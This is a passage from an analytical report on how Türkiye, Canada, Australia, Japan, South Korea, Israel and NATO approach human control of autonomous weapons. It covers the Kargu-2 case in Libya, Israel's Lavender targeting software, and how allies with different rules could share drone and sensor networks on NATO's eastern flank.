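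Türkiye formally stated in Geneva that human control is not a new legal standard and need not be constant, so the control it calls for might require little. Taken together, its statements seem to mean that people must control autonomous weapons, that existing law already requires this, and that a commander can exercise that control in advance. If so, Türkiye's position is close to Britain's, despite Türkiye's stronger wording.

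Türkiye has not made its view on a binding treaty clear. On the expert group's last day, it called the agreed elements a "solid basis" for further work under whatever mandate the review conference chose, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not speak in the debates the following week. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five states that voted against the General Assembly's resolution in October. Türkiye is not among them, but it may have abstained.

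### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Türkiye also makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. Many people regard the drone, built by the defence company STM, as the first autonomous weapon to have attacked human beings. That view rests on a short passage in a UN report.

In 2019 the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar tried to capture Tripoli from the internationally recognised government, which Türkiye armed and supported. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that during a government offensive in 2020, combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find"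 capability.

Many news reports then said that an autonomous drone had hunted people down, and some said it had killed them, but the panel had shown neither. It did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target or identify anyone the drone had killed. Its wording also left unclear which attacks involved the Kargu-2 and which involved larger, remotely piloted drones. Even a weapon that can attack without a data link may be attacking a target that an operator marked.

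The panel was investigating whether Türkiye had broken the embargo. It only needed to show that the drone had reached Libya, so it had little reason to establish how the software worked. The panel did not explain how it knew what operators had programmed, and its account of the drone's abilities may have come from the manufacturer's publicity.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, disputed the panel's description, telling Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying this. It had also advertised the drone's autonomous mode and its use of machine learning against moving targets, which helps explain why the panel's description seemed believable. But "autonomous mode" might refer only to flying, or to following a target that the operator has chosen.

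The Libyan case is therefore weaker evidence than the attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, where investigators reported finding recognition software and no antenna. A Kargu-2 may have selected a target in Libya, but confirming this would require the version of the drone's software used in 2020, mission records, or testimony from the people who launched it.

### What best explains the differences

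If fear of Russia determined these positions, the states on its border should be the most opposed to new rules.

| State | Land border with Russia | View on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Wants it as an aim of negotiations |
| Estonia | Yes | Opposed in 2025 |
| Poland | Yes | Opposed in 2025 |
| Latvia and Lithuania | Yes | Unclear |
| Belgium | No | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
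| France | No | Could accept negotiations |
| Germany | No | Ready to negotiate in 2025, less explicit in 2026 |
| Italy and Spain | No | Favour an instrument, form unstated |
| Netherlands | No | Favoured a protocol in 2022, more reserved since |
| Türkiye | No | Unclear |

Distance from Russia helps explain the positions of Estonia, Poland and Belgium, but not Norway's. The threat from Russia may be better measured by how much a country could lose quickly. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, a long way from Oslo, whereas a Russian attack could threaten most of Estonia within days. By this measure, the threat explains the reluctance of Poland and Estonia fairly well. It does not explain Türkiye's ambiguity, or why Belgium campaigns for a treaty while Spain, which is even further from Russia, does not.

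The size of a country's arms industry is a poor guide to whether its government supports a treaty. France is one of the world's largest arms exporters and was the first EU member to publish a defence AI strategy, in 2019, yet it could accept negotiations. Norway wants a binding instrument, although Kongsberg, a major missile manufacturer that is also helping to build San, is based there. Estonia, whose industry is far smaller, was opposed. Industry seems to have more influence on what governments want a treaty to permit. France's category of "partially autonomous" weapons would protect most of what its companies might want to sell, and the Dutch government mentioned industry explicitly. Türkiye, a leading exporter of drones, stated for the record that "control" does not mean constant control.

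Domestic politics better explains the positions of countries that push for new law. Belgium's parliament called for a ban eight years before Belgian diplomats proposed negotiations. Norway's government platform commits it to regulating these weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected weapons operating "entirely without human control" and promised to work for an international ban. The government that made that promise has since left office, which might help to explain why Germany was less explicit in 2026. But almost any position can look like the product of domestic politics after the fact. Dutch ministers also made a promise to parliament, and the government still became more cautious.

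The threat from Russia probably best explains why some countries oppose a treaty, and domestic politics why others actively support one. Neither conclusion is secure, because there are few countries to compare and the evidence on Poland and Estonia comes from one campaign website's list. A clear national statement from either government would be better evidence than these inferences.

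## Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel

Canada is the only one of these five countries in NATO, but the others build, buy or operate weapons with NATO members. Australia shares military technology with the United States and Britain through the AUKUS partnership. Japan is developing a combat aircraft with Britain and Italy, South Korea sells tanks and howitzers to Poland, and Germany has bought an Israeli missile defence system. An ally could therefore come to depend on software built to another country's standard of human control.

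### Canada

Canada has published the strictest rule of the five. Under the Department of National Defence's *Guiding Principles*, part of its military AI strategy, applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". A department spokesperson told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that human involvement means someone can challenge biased data and a decision-maker can be held accountable (Reevely, 2026, *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*).

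If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, a Canadian version of the brigade's drone could attack only a tank that its operator had approved. The rule would forbid the countdown mode and hunting for tanks after losing the link, both of which American and British policy can allow.

Canada uses looser language abroad. Its 2024 submission to the United Nations, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, calls for "appropriate human involvement" and opposes "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning weapons without such involvement. This is as circular as the British promise, although Canada acknowledged that states had yet to agree where the line falls and proposed working on that next. It also said that "involvement" includes human judgement and human control, so it does not share Washington's objection to the word "control".

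The two standards are compatible, since approving every attack is one form of appropriate involvement. But only the domestic standard would stop a commander from letting a machine choose the target. That standard is a principle in a strategy, which a government can drop much more easily than a law. Martin (2026) argues in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* that Canada has enacted no meaningful domestic constraints on these weapons.

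Martin describes Canada's approach to a treaty as "studied ambiguity". In 2024 the government said a binding instrument was one option, but that it was unclear what gaps in existing law it would fill. Martin wants Canada to support a treaty based on the Geneva group's rolling text, because that text closely matches Canada's stated views. Canada's readiness in September 2026 to accept the stronger draft of the group's report supports his argument. Its hesitation seems to be more about a treaty's legal form than its content.

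The Canadian Army's current purchases hardly test the rule. Its Minerva programme is looking for Arctic surveillance drones, cargo drones and a cheap aerial spotter that would let artillery crews hit targets they cannot see, according to CityNews' *As drones reshape war around the world* (2026). Soldiers using the spotter still decide whether to fire. The Defence Drone Initiative will be a better test, as it is meant to speed up development of AI-enabled autonomous drones for the armed forces and coast guard, according to the OECD's *Canada Launches Defence Drone Initiative for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2026).

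Reevely doubts that Canada can keep its rule while the United States and China race ahead. Leah West, a former Canadian officer who teaches at Carleton University, questions whether the rule matters everywhere. She told Reevely that attack drones in Ukraine already switch to automated modes near their targets, where there are only military objectives. She worries about populated areas, where she thinks current systems are not ready. Canada has about 3,000 military personnel in Latvia, according to The News International's *NATO commander urges Canada to invest in drones and AI*. A war there could well begin where civilians were still living, so the case for keeping the rule is stronger for Canada's main NATO deployment than the Ukrainian front suggests.

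### Australia

Australia has no rule that a person must approve each target. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) makes a named official, the "Accountable Officer", responsible for each AI system at each stage of its life. That officer must ensure the system has an appropriate "control model". The policy's examples include a human in or on the loop, but also "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which AI systems work with one another.

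An officer could therefore approve any of the first three settings of the brigade's drone if the safeguards were proportionate to the risk. The policy does require documented risks and limits, legal reviews of new weapons, reliable performance and a traceable link between a system's inputs and outputs. Six months later, diplomats in Geneva removed reliability and traceability from the expert group's report, so on these two points Australia holds its own forces to a stricter standard than the report sets for states.

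An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, calls Australia's position in Geneva "permissive in form and AUKUS-aligned in substance". This is a contributor's opinion, not an official statement. The contributor's evidence is that Australia co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain and did not join the 42 states that made a joint statement in September 2025.

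"Permissive" is fair, given how much the March policy leaves to the Accountable Officer. "AUKUS-aligned" is less accurate, because the other two AUKUS partners, Britain and the United States, disagree about human control. In 2025 Australia and Britain supported the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the United States opposed it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

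The Cove also describes the 42 states as advocates of "meaningful human control". But their statement mainly said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, which used the "context-appropriate" wording that Australia supports. Australia's absence is therefore better evidence of its view on a treaty than of its view on human control. According to Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Australia opposes a new binding instrument and considers existing law sufficient.

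The article's more original point is about coalition operations. In its hypothetical example, an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's software and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The commander asks a legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, and no published Australian doctrine settles the matter. The contributor suggests remedies that a unit could try by itself, such as requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes and giving the legal officer a set list of questions. One of those questions, whether the target would count as lawful on evidence independent of the AI, might have saved the school in Minab.

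Australia is spending more than A$2 billion on the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, and A$1.7 billion on the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine. Powell reports that both can carry out strikes. In a trial in late 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile. This showed that the aircraft can complete an attack, but not that it can choose a target, since the people running a trial provide one.

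Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable link, and that anyone with such a link might as well fly the aircraft remotely. That overstates the problem, because approving a target takes a few seconds of contact while remote flying takes constant contact. The crew of a nearby fighter could approve a Ghost Bat's shot without piloting it. Baker's objection applies better to the Ghost Shark, because radio signals barely travel through seawater. A submerged vehicle would have to surface or raise an antenna to get approval, which could give away its position. If Australia arms the Ghost Shark, its Accountable Officer will probably find it harder to choose a control model than the Ghost Bat's will.

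Anduril, the American company behind the Altius drones, also makes the Ghost Shark. In *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, Byrne (2026) argued in February that the government seemed unwilling to place any limits on autonomous weapons. The policy that followed in March does set limits, but they concern process and accountability and do not rule out any kind of weapon.

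### Japan and South Korea

Japan has said for years that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2025 its defence ministry wrote this position into guidelines for equipment that uses AI. Officials classify each project's risk by how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. They then check that high-risk projects comply with the law and keep humans involved, and a fully autonomous lethal weapon should not pass.

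As in Britain, much depends on what "fully" means. A drone that selected a tank within limits set by a commander might be allowed, because a person was involved. The guidelines also apply to research and development, so they seem to have less influence over how Japanese forces use a weapon bought from abroad. The combat aircraft that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy could be an important test. If uncrewed aircraft fly alongside it, the three governments will have to agree on what the shared software may do, or build in settings that each can restrict.

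Japan has been more cautious about new law. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that blocked progress towards binding rules at the previous review conference.

South Korea's record is similar. In an earlier round of the Geneva talks, it and four other states (Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States) "strongly opposed" work on a treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. South Korea has since moved at least far enough to sponsor the American-led draft articles of 2023, which are probably the best guide to its standard for human control. They would let a commander set limits in advance instead of approving each attack.

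In the 2000s, a Samsung company in South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a sentry machine gun with cameras and heat sensors that can detect people approaching the border with North Korea. Reports differ on whether it could fire by itself, and the company said a person had to give approval. The maker of a later sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, said it had built the weapon to fire automatically and then added safeguards because customers wanted them.

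A fixed gun overlooking a closed border zone meets the usual conditions on where a weapon may operate better than almost any drone, because it cannot move into a town and few civilians should be nearby. But its target is a human being, and North Korean soldiers sometimes cross the border to defect. In automatic mode, the gun would need to distinguish a defector from an attacker, and someone walking out of the dark with raised hands may be hard for a sensor to classify. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would prohibit that mode however small the area. The American directive would not prohibit it but would require senior reviews.

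### Israel's munitions

Israel has opposed both a treaty and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In Geneva its diplomats have generally preferred to talk about human judgment over a weapon's whole life. This is close to the American standard and, like it, compatible with a weapon that finds its own targets.

Israel has exported an autonomous weapon, the radar-hunting Harpy, since the 1990s. The Harop, a later munition from the same manufacturer, carries a camera and sends video to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack. It can reportedly also home in on radars by itself. If so, the Harop is an autonomous weapon only in that mode, and a buyer's rules for using it matter more than how it is classified.

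The Harpy has caused much less controversy than Israeli software that does not control a weapon, perhaps because the Harpy's target profile is narrow and military radars are usually lawful targets.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Cove. It described heavy reliance on the software's lists and very short checks by the people who approved attacks. The best-known figures, all disputed, are a list of up to 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10% and checks lasting about 20 seconds.

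The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists but said it is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They said their systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the reported figures baseless. According to War on the Rocks, Amnesty International and a UN commission have accused Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through the reported use of Lavender, which Israel denies.

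The army is right that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, even if the critics' account of it is accurate. Lavender recommended people as targets, officers approved them, and other personnel carried out the attacks with ordinary weapons. But this does not answer the main allegation, that the approval meant very little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At two minutes each, it would take about 154 shifts, and two minutes is still a short time to decide whether someone is a combatant. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would have included 3,700 people by mistake.

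The accuracy of those calculations depends on the anonymous officers' figures. Outsiders cannot check these figures against the army's records, and the army has not published records that would disprove them. The Cove concludes that Israel's procedures were either inadequate or too poorly documented to withstand independent review. Good records may also exist but remain secret, in which case allies still could not tell whether the checks worked.

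The number of targets may matter as much as the time spent on each. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told Reevely that Israeli forces had gone from roughly 100 targets a year to 100 a day. Software that produces targets this quickly can overwhelm the people who are supposed to check them, as in the earlier example of one operator and 40 drones.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover Israel's Harpy but not its Lavender software, which reportedly helped to select thousands of people as targets. The British and Australian policies on military AI do apply to software of this kind. The Government of Canada says it has asked for future UN resolutions to go further on automation bias and over-reliance by operators, which are much closer to the problem the officers described.

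### Who sides with Washington

| State | Binding treaty | "Judgement and control" |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Undecided | Accepts both terms |
| Australia | Opposed | Supported the phrase in 2025 |
| Japan | Helped to block progress in 2021, present view unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea | Opposed in an earlier round, present view unclear | Unclear |
| Israel | Opposed | Opposed the phrase in 2025 |

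Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea have often worked with the United States on the law governing autonomous weapons. Before the draft articles of 2023, all four had joined the United States and Britain in proposing principles and good practices that appeared to be voluntary, according to Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that Japan, South Korea and Israel also agree with the United States that the talks should cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Ukraine, Russia and China agree too, so this position is weak evidence of alignment with Washington.

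Israel is the only one of the five that also votes with the United States against the General Assembly's resolutions. It abstained on the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations, and voted against the latest one in October 2026. In December 2025, Israel and the United States were two of the five states that opposed a resolution on military AI that mainly arranged further discussions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea neither voted against it nor abstained.

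Australia is the clearest example of a country that agrees with Washington about the treaty but not the wording. It can accept the word "control" because the qualifier "context-appropriate" lets its officers decide what control means. Canada's domestic rule would remove much of that freedom, but Canada has not asked other states to adopt the rule.

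## What NATO has agreed as an alliance

NATO has adopted common principles for military AI but no rule that settles whether a drone may choose its own target. Among its members, Canada has a published rule that would forbid its forces to allow this, while American and British policy could permit it.

### What the alliance can decide

NATO takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 32 members can block one. The members agree on principles, plans and technical standards, such as the data formats that let one country display another's radar data. But each country owns most of the weapons its forces would use in a war, carries out its own weapons reviews and remains responsible for obeying the law of war.

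In an allied operation, governments can agree on common rules of engagement, but each may add a national caveat, a restriction on what its own forces may do. Canada could therefore require its troops in Latvia to keep a person in the loop even if nearby allies did not, but its caveat would not stop those allies from releasing a drone that Canada would have rejected.

### The Principles of Responsible Use

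In 2021 NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI, which cover everything from logistics software to weapons. Under these principles, AI must be lawful, reliable and governable. People must be able to understand and trace what it does, someone must be accountable for it, and its developers and users must try to reduce bias.

Allies promise to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and say that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". A person must therefore answer for what the AI does, but need not approve each target. If a commander with the proper authority sends a drone to attack any tank on a particular road, responsibility is clear even though the drone picks the tank.

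The governability principle might be stricter. It requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to take steps, such as deactivation, when a system behaves in unintended ways. But a government could argue that a timer that ends the mission is enough for a drone that has lost its communications link, and the published text does not rule that out.

The allies called the principles a baseline and agreed that the principles do not supersede national or international obligations. Canada can therefore keep its stricter rule, but its allies do not have to follow it.

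The principles cover only AI, so they also exclude some autonomous weapons, probably including the Harpy. NATO has a separate plan for autonomous systems, but it applies the principles only to "AI-enabled" ones. The plan aligns NATO's position on lethal autonomous weapons with guiding principles that the parties to the CCW endorsed in 2019, which affirm that the law of war applies in full. The plan sets no further limit on which targets a machine may select.

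Every NATO member, including the United States, has endorsed reliability and traceability for its military AI. The Geneva report of September 2026 includes neither commitment. Governments probably find such promises easier to make in a political document among allies than in a text that might become a treaty.

In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy and kept all six principles. The revision dealt mainly with generative AI, testing and technical standards. It also listed accountability when people and machines work together among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", which suggests the allies did not think they had settled it. NATO released only a summary at the time (Breaking Defense, 2024), so the full text may contain more.

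The Estonian think tank ICDS doubts that this consensus still holds. Its *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that Washington has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles. American policy has put more weight on speed, but President Trump's June memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and controllable. European buyers would be wise to check each weapon anyway, because two governments can endorse such loose principles and still disagree about a particular drone.

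### The Data and AI Review Board

NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one expert, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board does not approve or reject weapons.

The board's main tasks are to write practical guides and develop a certification standard for responsible AI (NATO, 2022). This will be a process standard, so it should mostly cover how a team develops and checks a system, and is unlikely to specify how much freedom a drone may have to choose targets. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

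NATO's own bodies must follow the standard once the board issues it, and the people running their AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. National governments may use or ignore the board's work. Germany could therefore send a new attack drone to its brigade in Lithuania without showing it to the board, and no American or British approval process depends on its opinion.

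### The January 2026 study of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in NATO's research. The alliance's Science and Technology Organization released a technical report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. A research task group, HFM-330, spent about four years producing it under the organisation's panel on human factors and medicine.

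The group looked for ways to design and maintain control. Its scenarios include an armed ground robot, and it distinguishes kinds of control by asking three questions:

- When do people exercise control, in real time or beforehand?
- Does one person exercise it, or do several share it?
- Is it direct or indirect?

The first question leaves room for weapons that select targets within limits set before launch, as the British and American policies do.

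The researchers concluded that human control of a weapon depends not only on engineering but also on training, organisation and decisions made throughout the system's life. They identified 17 possible methods for maintaining control, from design guidelines to ways of measuring whether operators understand the situation. A "holistic bowtie model" shows how measures for an individual operator relate to those for the whole system, the organisation and society. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a model of this kind. One co-author of that chapter, van Diggelen of the Dutch research institute TNO, chairs several NATO groups on the subject.

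Both Patriot shootdowns support the group's main conclusion, since a person was at the controls each time and the causes included training, software and communications. The 17 methods are less certain. Nordic Defence Sector, summarising NATO's press release, reports that the group found no universal solution and hopes others will build on its methods in further research. A procurement official could find useful ideas in the list, but it is not a tested minimum standard.

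The study is not alliance policy, and its conclusions do not commit NATO's members. Countries choose whether to take part in such research and pay for it themselves. Members would have struggled to agree on the study because the United States rejects the term in its title. British defence researchers later drew on the group's work for a paper that used the British phrase in its title instead, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*.

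### The reported debate about looser limits

On 30 May 2026 the Financial Times described "a growing debate inside Nato" over whether Western armed forces must relax long-standing ethical constraints. Its evidence came almost entirely from Britain. It quoted Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, on being able to take the human out of the loop, and cited an unnamed senior British military official who warned in a December lecture that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. The article named no other ally that wanted looser limits and described no formal proposal to NATO.

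Two days later, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO countries were debating the same thing. It did not name them either, and it was a short item that drew on the Financial Times. These reports are good evidence of a British debate, but they do not show that any government asked the alliance to change its principles. Officials from other countries may well have been discussing the subject privately.

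In a better-documented request on air defence from the same period, NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, asked allies to drop national restrictions on dealing with drones before the Ankara summit, and put proposals for greater flexibility to all 32 ambassadors, according to DroneXL (2026). He had told the US Senate in March that NATO was rewriting its standing air and missile defence plan for the first time in decades. National restrictions can determine whether an allied pilot or missile crew may fire at a drone over a particular country. Lifting them would make it easier for a crew with standing permission to fire to switch its battery to automatic, but it would not allow a machine to choose the target.

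NATO leaders promised in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, to invest in air defence and uncrewed systems. They also said they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The six-paragraph declaration does not mention autonomous weapons, human control, the Principles of Responsible Use or the restrictions that Grynkewich wanted lifted. The summit's industry forum launched Drone Edge, an initiative under which NATO (2026) opened a marketplace for counter-drone technology in November.

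The allies therefore did not publicly change their common position on human control. NATO still lists the 2021 and 2024 strategies as current.

### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

The alliance's largest practical test is the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a planned network of sensors, drones and other weapons from Finland to the Black Sea. US Army Europe and Africa developed the plan with NATO's Allied Land Command to stop Russia from seizing territory before the allies can respond.

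Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, the American planner who led the work, describes three layers in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026). Sensors would find Russian forces in a detection zone, cheap drones would weaken them in a disruption zone, and artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would attack the rest in a destruction zone. Few soldiers would be in the area at first, because planners want machines to take the early losses.

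#### From sensor to strike

A "data backbone" lets national systems exchange information while each country keeps its data in its own cloud. For example, a Lithuanian drone that detected a column of armoured vehicles crossing the border would send the detection to the backbone. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that at a trial in Germany in June 2026, engineers received Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would use.

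Software then compares the detection with satellite images, radar and ground sensors. The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*, which relies on internal documents obtained by the German newspaper BILD, reports that Palantir's Maven would sort this information. A commander would choose a drone, artillery or a rocket launcher based on the range and the target's value. The order could go to a unit from another country, because Rosenberg wants one ally to be able to engage a threat that another has detected.

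As with the British Army's ASGARD, whether a person chooses the target depends on the weapon. If the commander orders artillery to fire at the column, a person has chosen the target, but if the commander sends a group of drones, software may decide which vehicles to hit. If the column scatters before the drones arrive, neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva definition makes clear whether a person has still chosen the targets.

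Some allied officers foresee a more automatic sequence. Brigadier General Chris Gent of Allied Land Command told C4ISRNET (2026) that the idea is for sensors to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a gun, a jammer or an attack drone. Gent acknowledged that allies differ in how much permission they give autonomous sensors to fire effectors, and called this a remaining hurdle. Rosenberg also lists "autonomy authorities" among the unsolved problems but considers them solvable.

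#### Who promises that people will decide

The clearest assurance of human control comes from Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who is product manager for the data backbone. "So the humans are deciding what the drone does," he said in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, adding that they don't need to fly it because "we don't have a million pilots". Digi24, citing Politico, also reports that Western officials say full autonomy is not the aim.

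Schiff's account is useful evidence of how the network's designers expect people to use it. But Schiff is a product manager and cannot bind NATO's 32 governments, and NATO does not appear to have published a rule containing the same commitment. Rosenberg expects mostly Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German, Dutch and other frontline units, not American ones, to operate the uncrewed zone. Their governments would decide what the units may do.

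Letting software fly the drones while people choose the targets would require far fewer people. Suppose 1,000 drones each propose one target an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes. About 34 people could check every proposal, whereas flying the drones by hand would take 1,000 pilots. In a massed attack, each drone might propose a target every ten minutes, and checking every proposal would take 200 people. A country that had trained only 34 would then be under great pressure to let the software approve its own proposals.

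Operators could also have little time to check targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, writes in its description of the initiative that the time from detection to strike on the eastern flank has fallen to as little as three to five minutes. A person could check one target in that time, but probably not a queue of them.

#### Whose rules apply

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers what happens when allies with different rules share a network. One ally might require a person to authorise every attack, while another lets a weapon attack by itself inside an approved area. If an attack goes wrong, responsibility could lie with the country that owns the weapon, the country whose sensor found the target or the commander who configured the network. Oktenli argues that NATO's principles do not determine who is responsible.

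The problem is smaller if one country only passes on a detection and a crew in another country decides whether to fire, because the crew would follow its own government's rules. But the crew might have no independent way to check what the foreign sensor had found, so its approval could mean as little as the planners' approval did in Minab.

Automatic triggering is harder, because if a Latvian sensor set off a Polish interceptor directly, no Polish soldier would decide on that shot. Poland would have made its decision earlier, by connecting the interceptor and accepting the settings under which it fires. Oktenli concedes that this problem is not yet a crisis, but it could also obstruct the project. The German Marshall Fund (2026) warns that allies will find it hard to field compatible systems without at least a baseline standard for specific military uses of AI.

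The first use will be defence against drones, and NATO aims for an initial capability in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). The first eight countries are Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria (myportal.gr, *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*). In a recent Romanian test, five specialists connected three different sensors to the national control centre in about four days. The eight governments may need much longer to agree on when one country's sensor is allowed to fire another country's weapon.

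## Limits the allies could share

NATO members could limit what drones on a shared network may do even if they never agree on a general definition of human control. They would first have to settle whose rule applies when several countries contribute to one attack.

### One truck and three allies

Suppose a Canadian surveillance drone in wartime Latvia detects a truck on a forest road. The nearest weapon, three minutes away, is an American attack drone that can recognise military vehicles. A Latvian officer commands the sector. Allies can already share equipment in this way. In exercises, the Australian, British and American navies have controlled one another's autonomous craft, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026).

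Canada's published principle requires a person to approve each target. American policy can let a drone choose its own target once a commander has set suitable limits. Latvia has no published national rule, so suppose its officers must be able to watch each attack and have 30 seconds to stop it. That is too little time for a proper check of one target, which takes two minutes.

| Whose standard governs | Time to strike | If jamming cuts the link | Legal risk | Trust |
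|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon owner's (United States) | 3 minutes | The attack goes ahead | Canada and Latvia take part in an attack that their own rules forbid | Cautious allies may withhold sensor data |
| The commander's (Latvia) | 3.5 minutes | No attack | Canada takes part in an attack that nobody individually approved | Allies must know who is on duty |
| The strictest (Canada) | 3 to 5 minutes | No attack | Lowest, if the approval is real | Allies in a hurry may avoid using Canadian sensors |

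Under the American standard, the officer has already approved attacks on military trucks along that road for the next 20 minutes, so the drone can attack without further approval. This is the fastest option and the only one that works through jamming. But Canada has then supplied the target for a strike that its own rule would forbid, and Oktenli warns that a cautious ally may discover this only afterwards. If Canada responds by withholding its sensor data, the network may miss the next truck.

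The Latvian standard makes responsibility clearest, because one officer both plans the attack and can stop it. However, the rule depends on the officer's nationality, so the same American drone needs a different mode if a Canadian takes over.

Meeting the Canadian standard may add no delay, because the officer can study the truck on video while the drone is on its way. But NATO's Link 16 network shares "tracks" rather than raw sensor data, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains. A track is a detection that the sensor's own system has already processed into an identified vehicle or aircraft. An officer who sees only a track can accept the Canadian system's conclusion but cannot check it. Delays also grow with the number of targets, and one person would need 40 minutes to check a column of 20 trucks.

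Each ally is responsible for its own weapons, so the weapon owner's standard probably governs in practice. The strictest standard looks like a better default for attacks on ground vehicles, if the allies employ enough people and send them pictures. It would be a dangerous default against incoming missiles, because one country's rule could stop another country's battery from defending itself.

### How allies with different rules already fight together

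Allies have faced Canada's problem before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs and forbids its parties to help anyone else use them. The United States never joined. Article 21 therefore lets parties take part in "military cooperation and operations" with states that might use the banned weapons, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025). The ICRC points out that parties must still encourage those states to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Parties also may not expressly request cluster munitions when they alone choose the munition.

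In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, a military lawyer explained why the word "exclusively" matters. In the lawyer's example, a Canadian soldier calls for air support without specifying a munition. The allied pilot arrives, tells the soldier what the aircraft is carrying and asks for authorisation. If the soldier agrees to cluster munitions, that is an express request. But the ally chose the munition when it armed the aircraft, so on Canada's reading the soldier has not broken the rule.

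Another witness, also on openparliament.ca, read a narrower interpretation from a commentary on the treaty. Under that interpretation, soldiers could call in a strike without any guarantee about the munitions, but only if they did not control the tactical decisions that followed. This might not protect the soldier who says yes to the pilot.

A similar clause for autonomous weapons would let Canada report the truck as long as Canadians did not choose the drone's autonomous mode. British experience suggests such a clause can work. Britain gives its troops a defence in criminal law when they operate with countries outside the treaty, and a minister told the House of Lords in June 2025 that British troops had fought effectively alongside all allies.

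But the parties have never agreed on what Article 21 permits. Human Rights Watch (2011) listed Belgium, Iceland, Norway and Slovenia among the states that saw no exception to the ban on assistance, or expressed a similar view. Human Rights Watch (2024) was still urging parties to discuss the question openly. Vague wording can help allies keep working together, but it puts soldiers at legal risk if a court reads the clause more strictly than they did. A similar clause would be harder to apply to drones, because the ally who supplied the target may be unable to see which mode the drone's software is set to, while a pilot can tell a soldier which bomb the aircraft is carrying.

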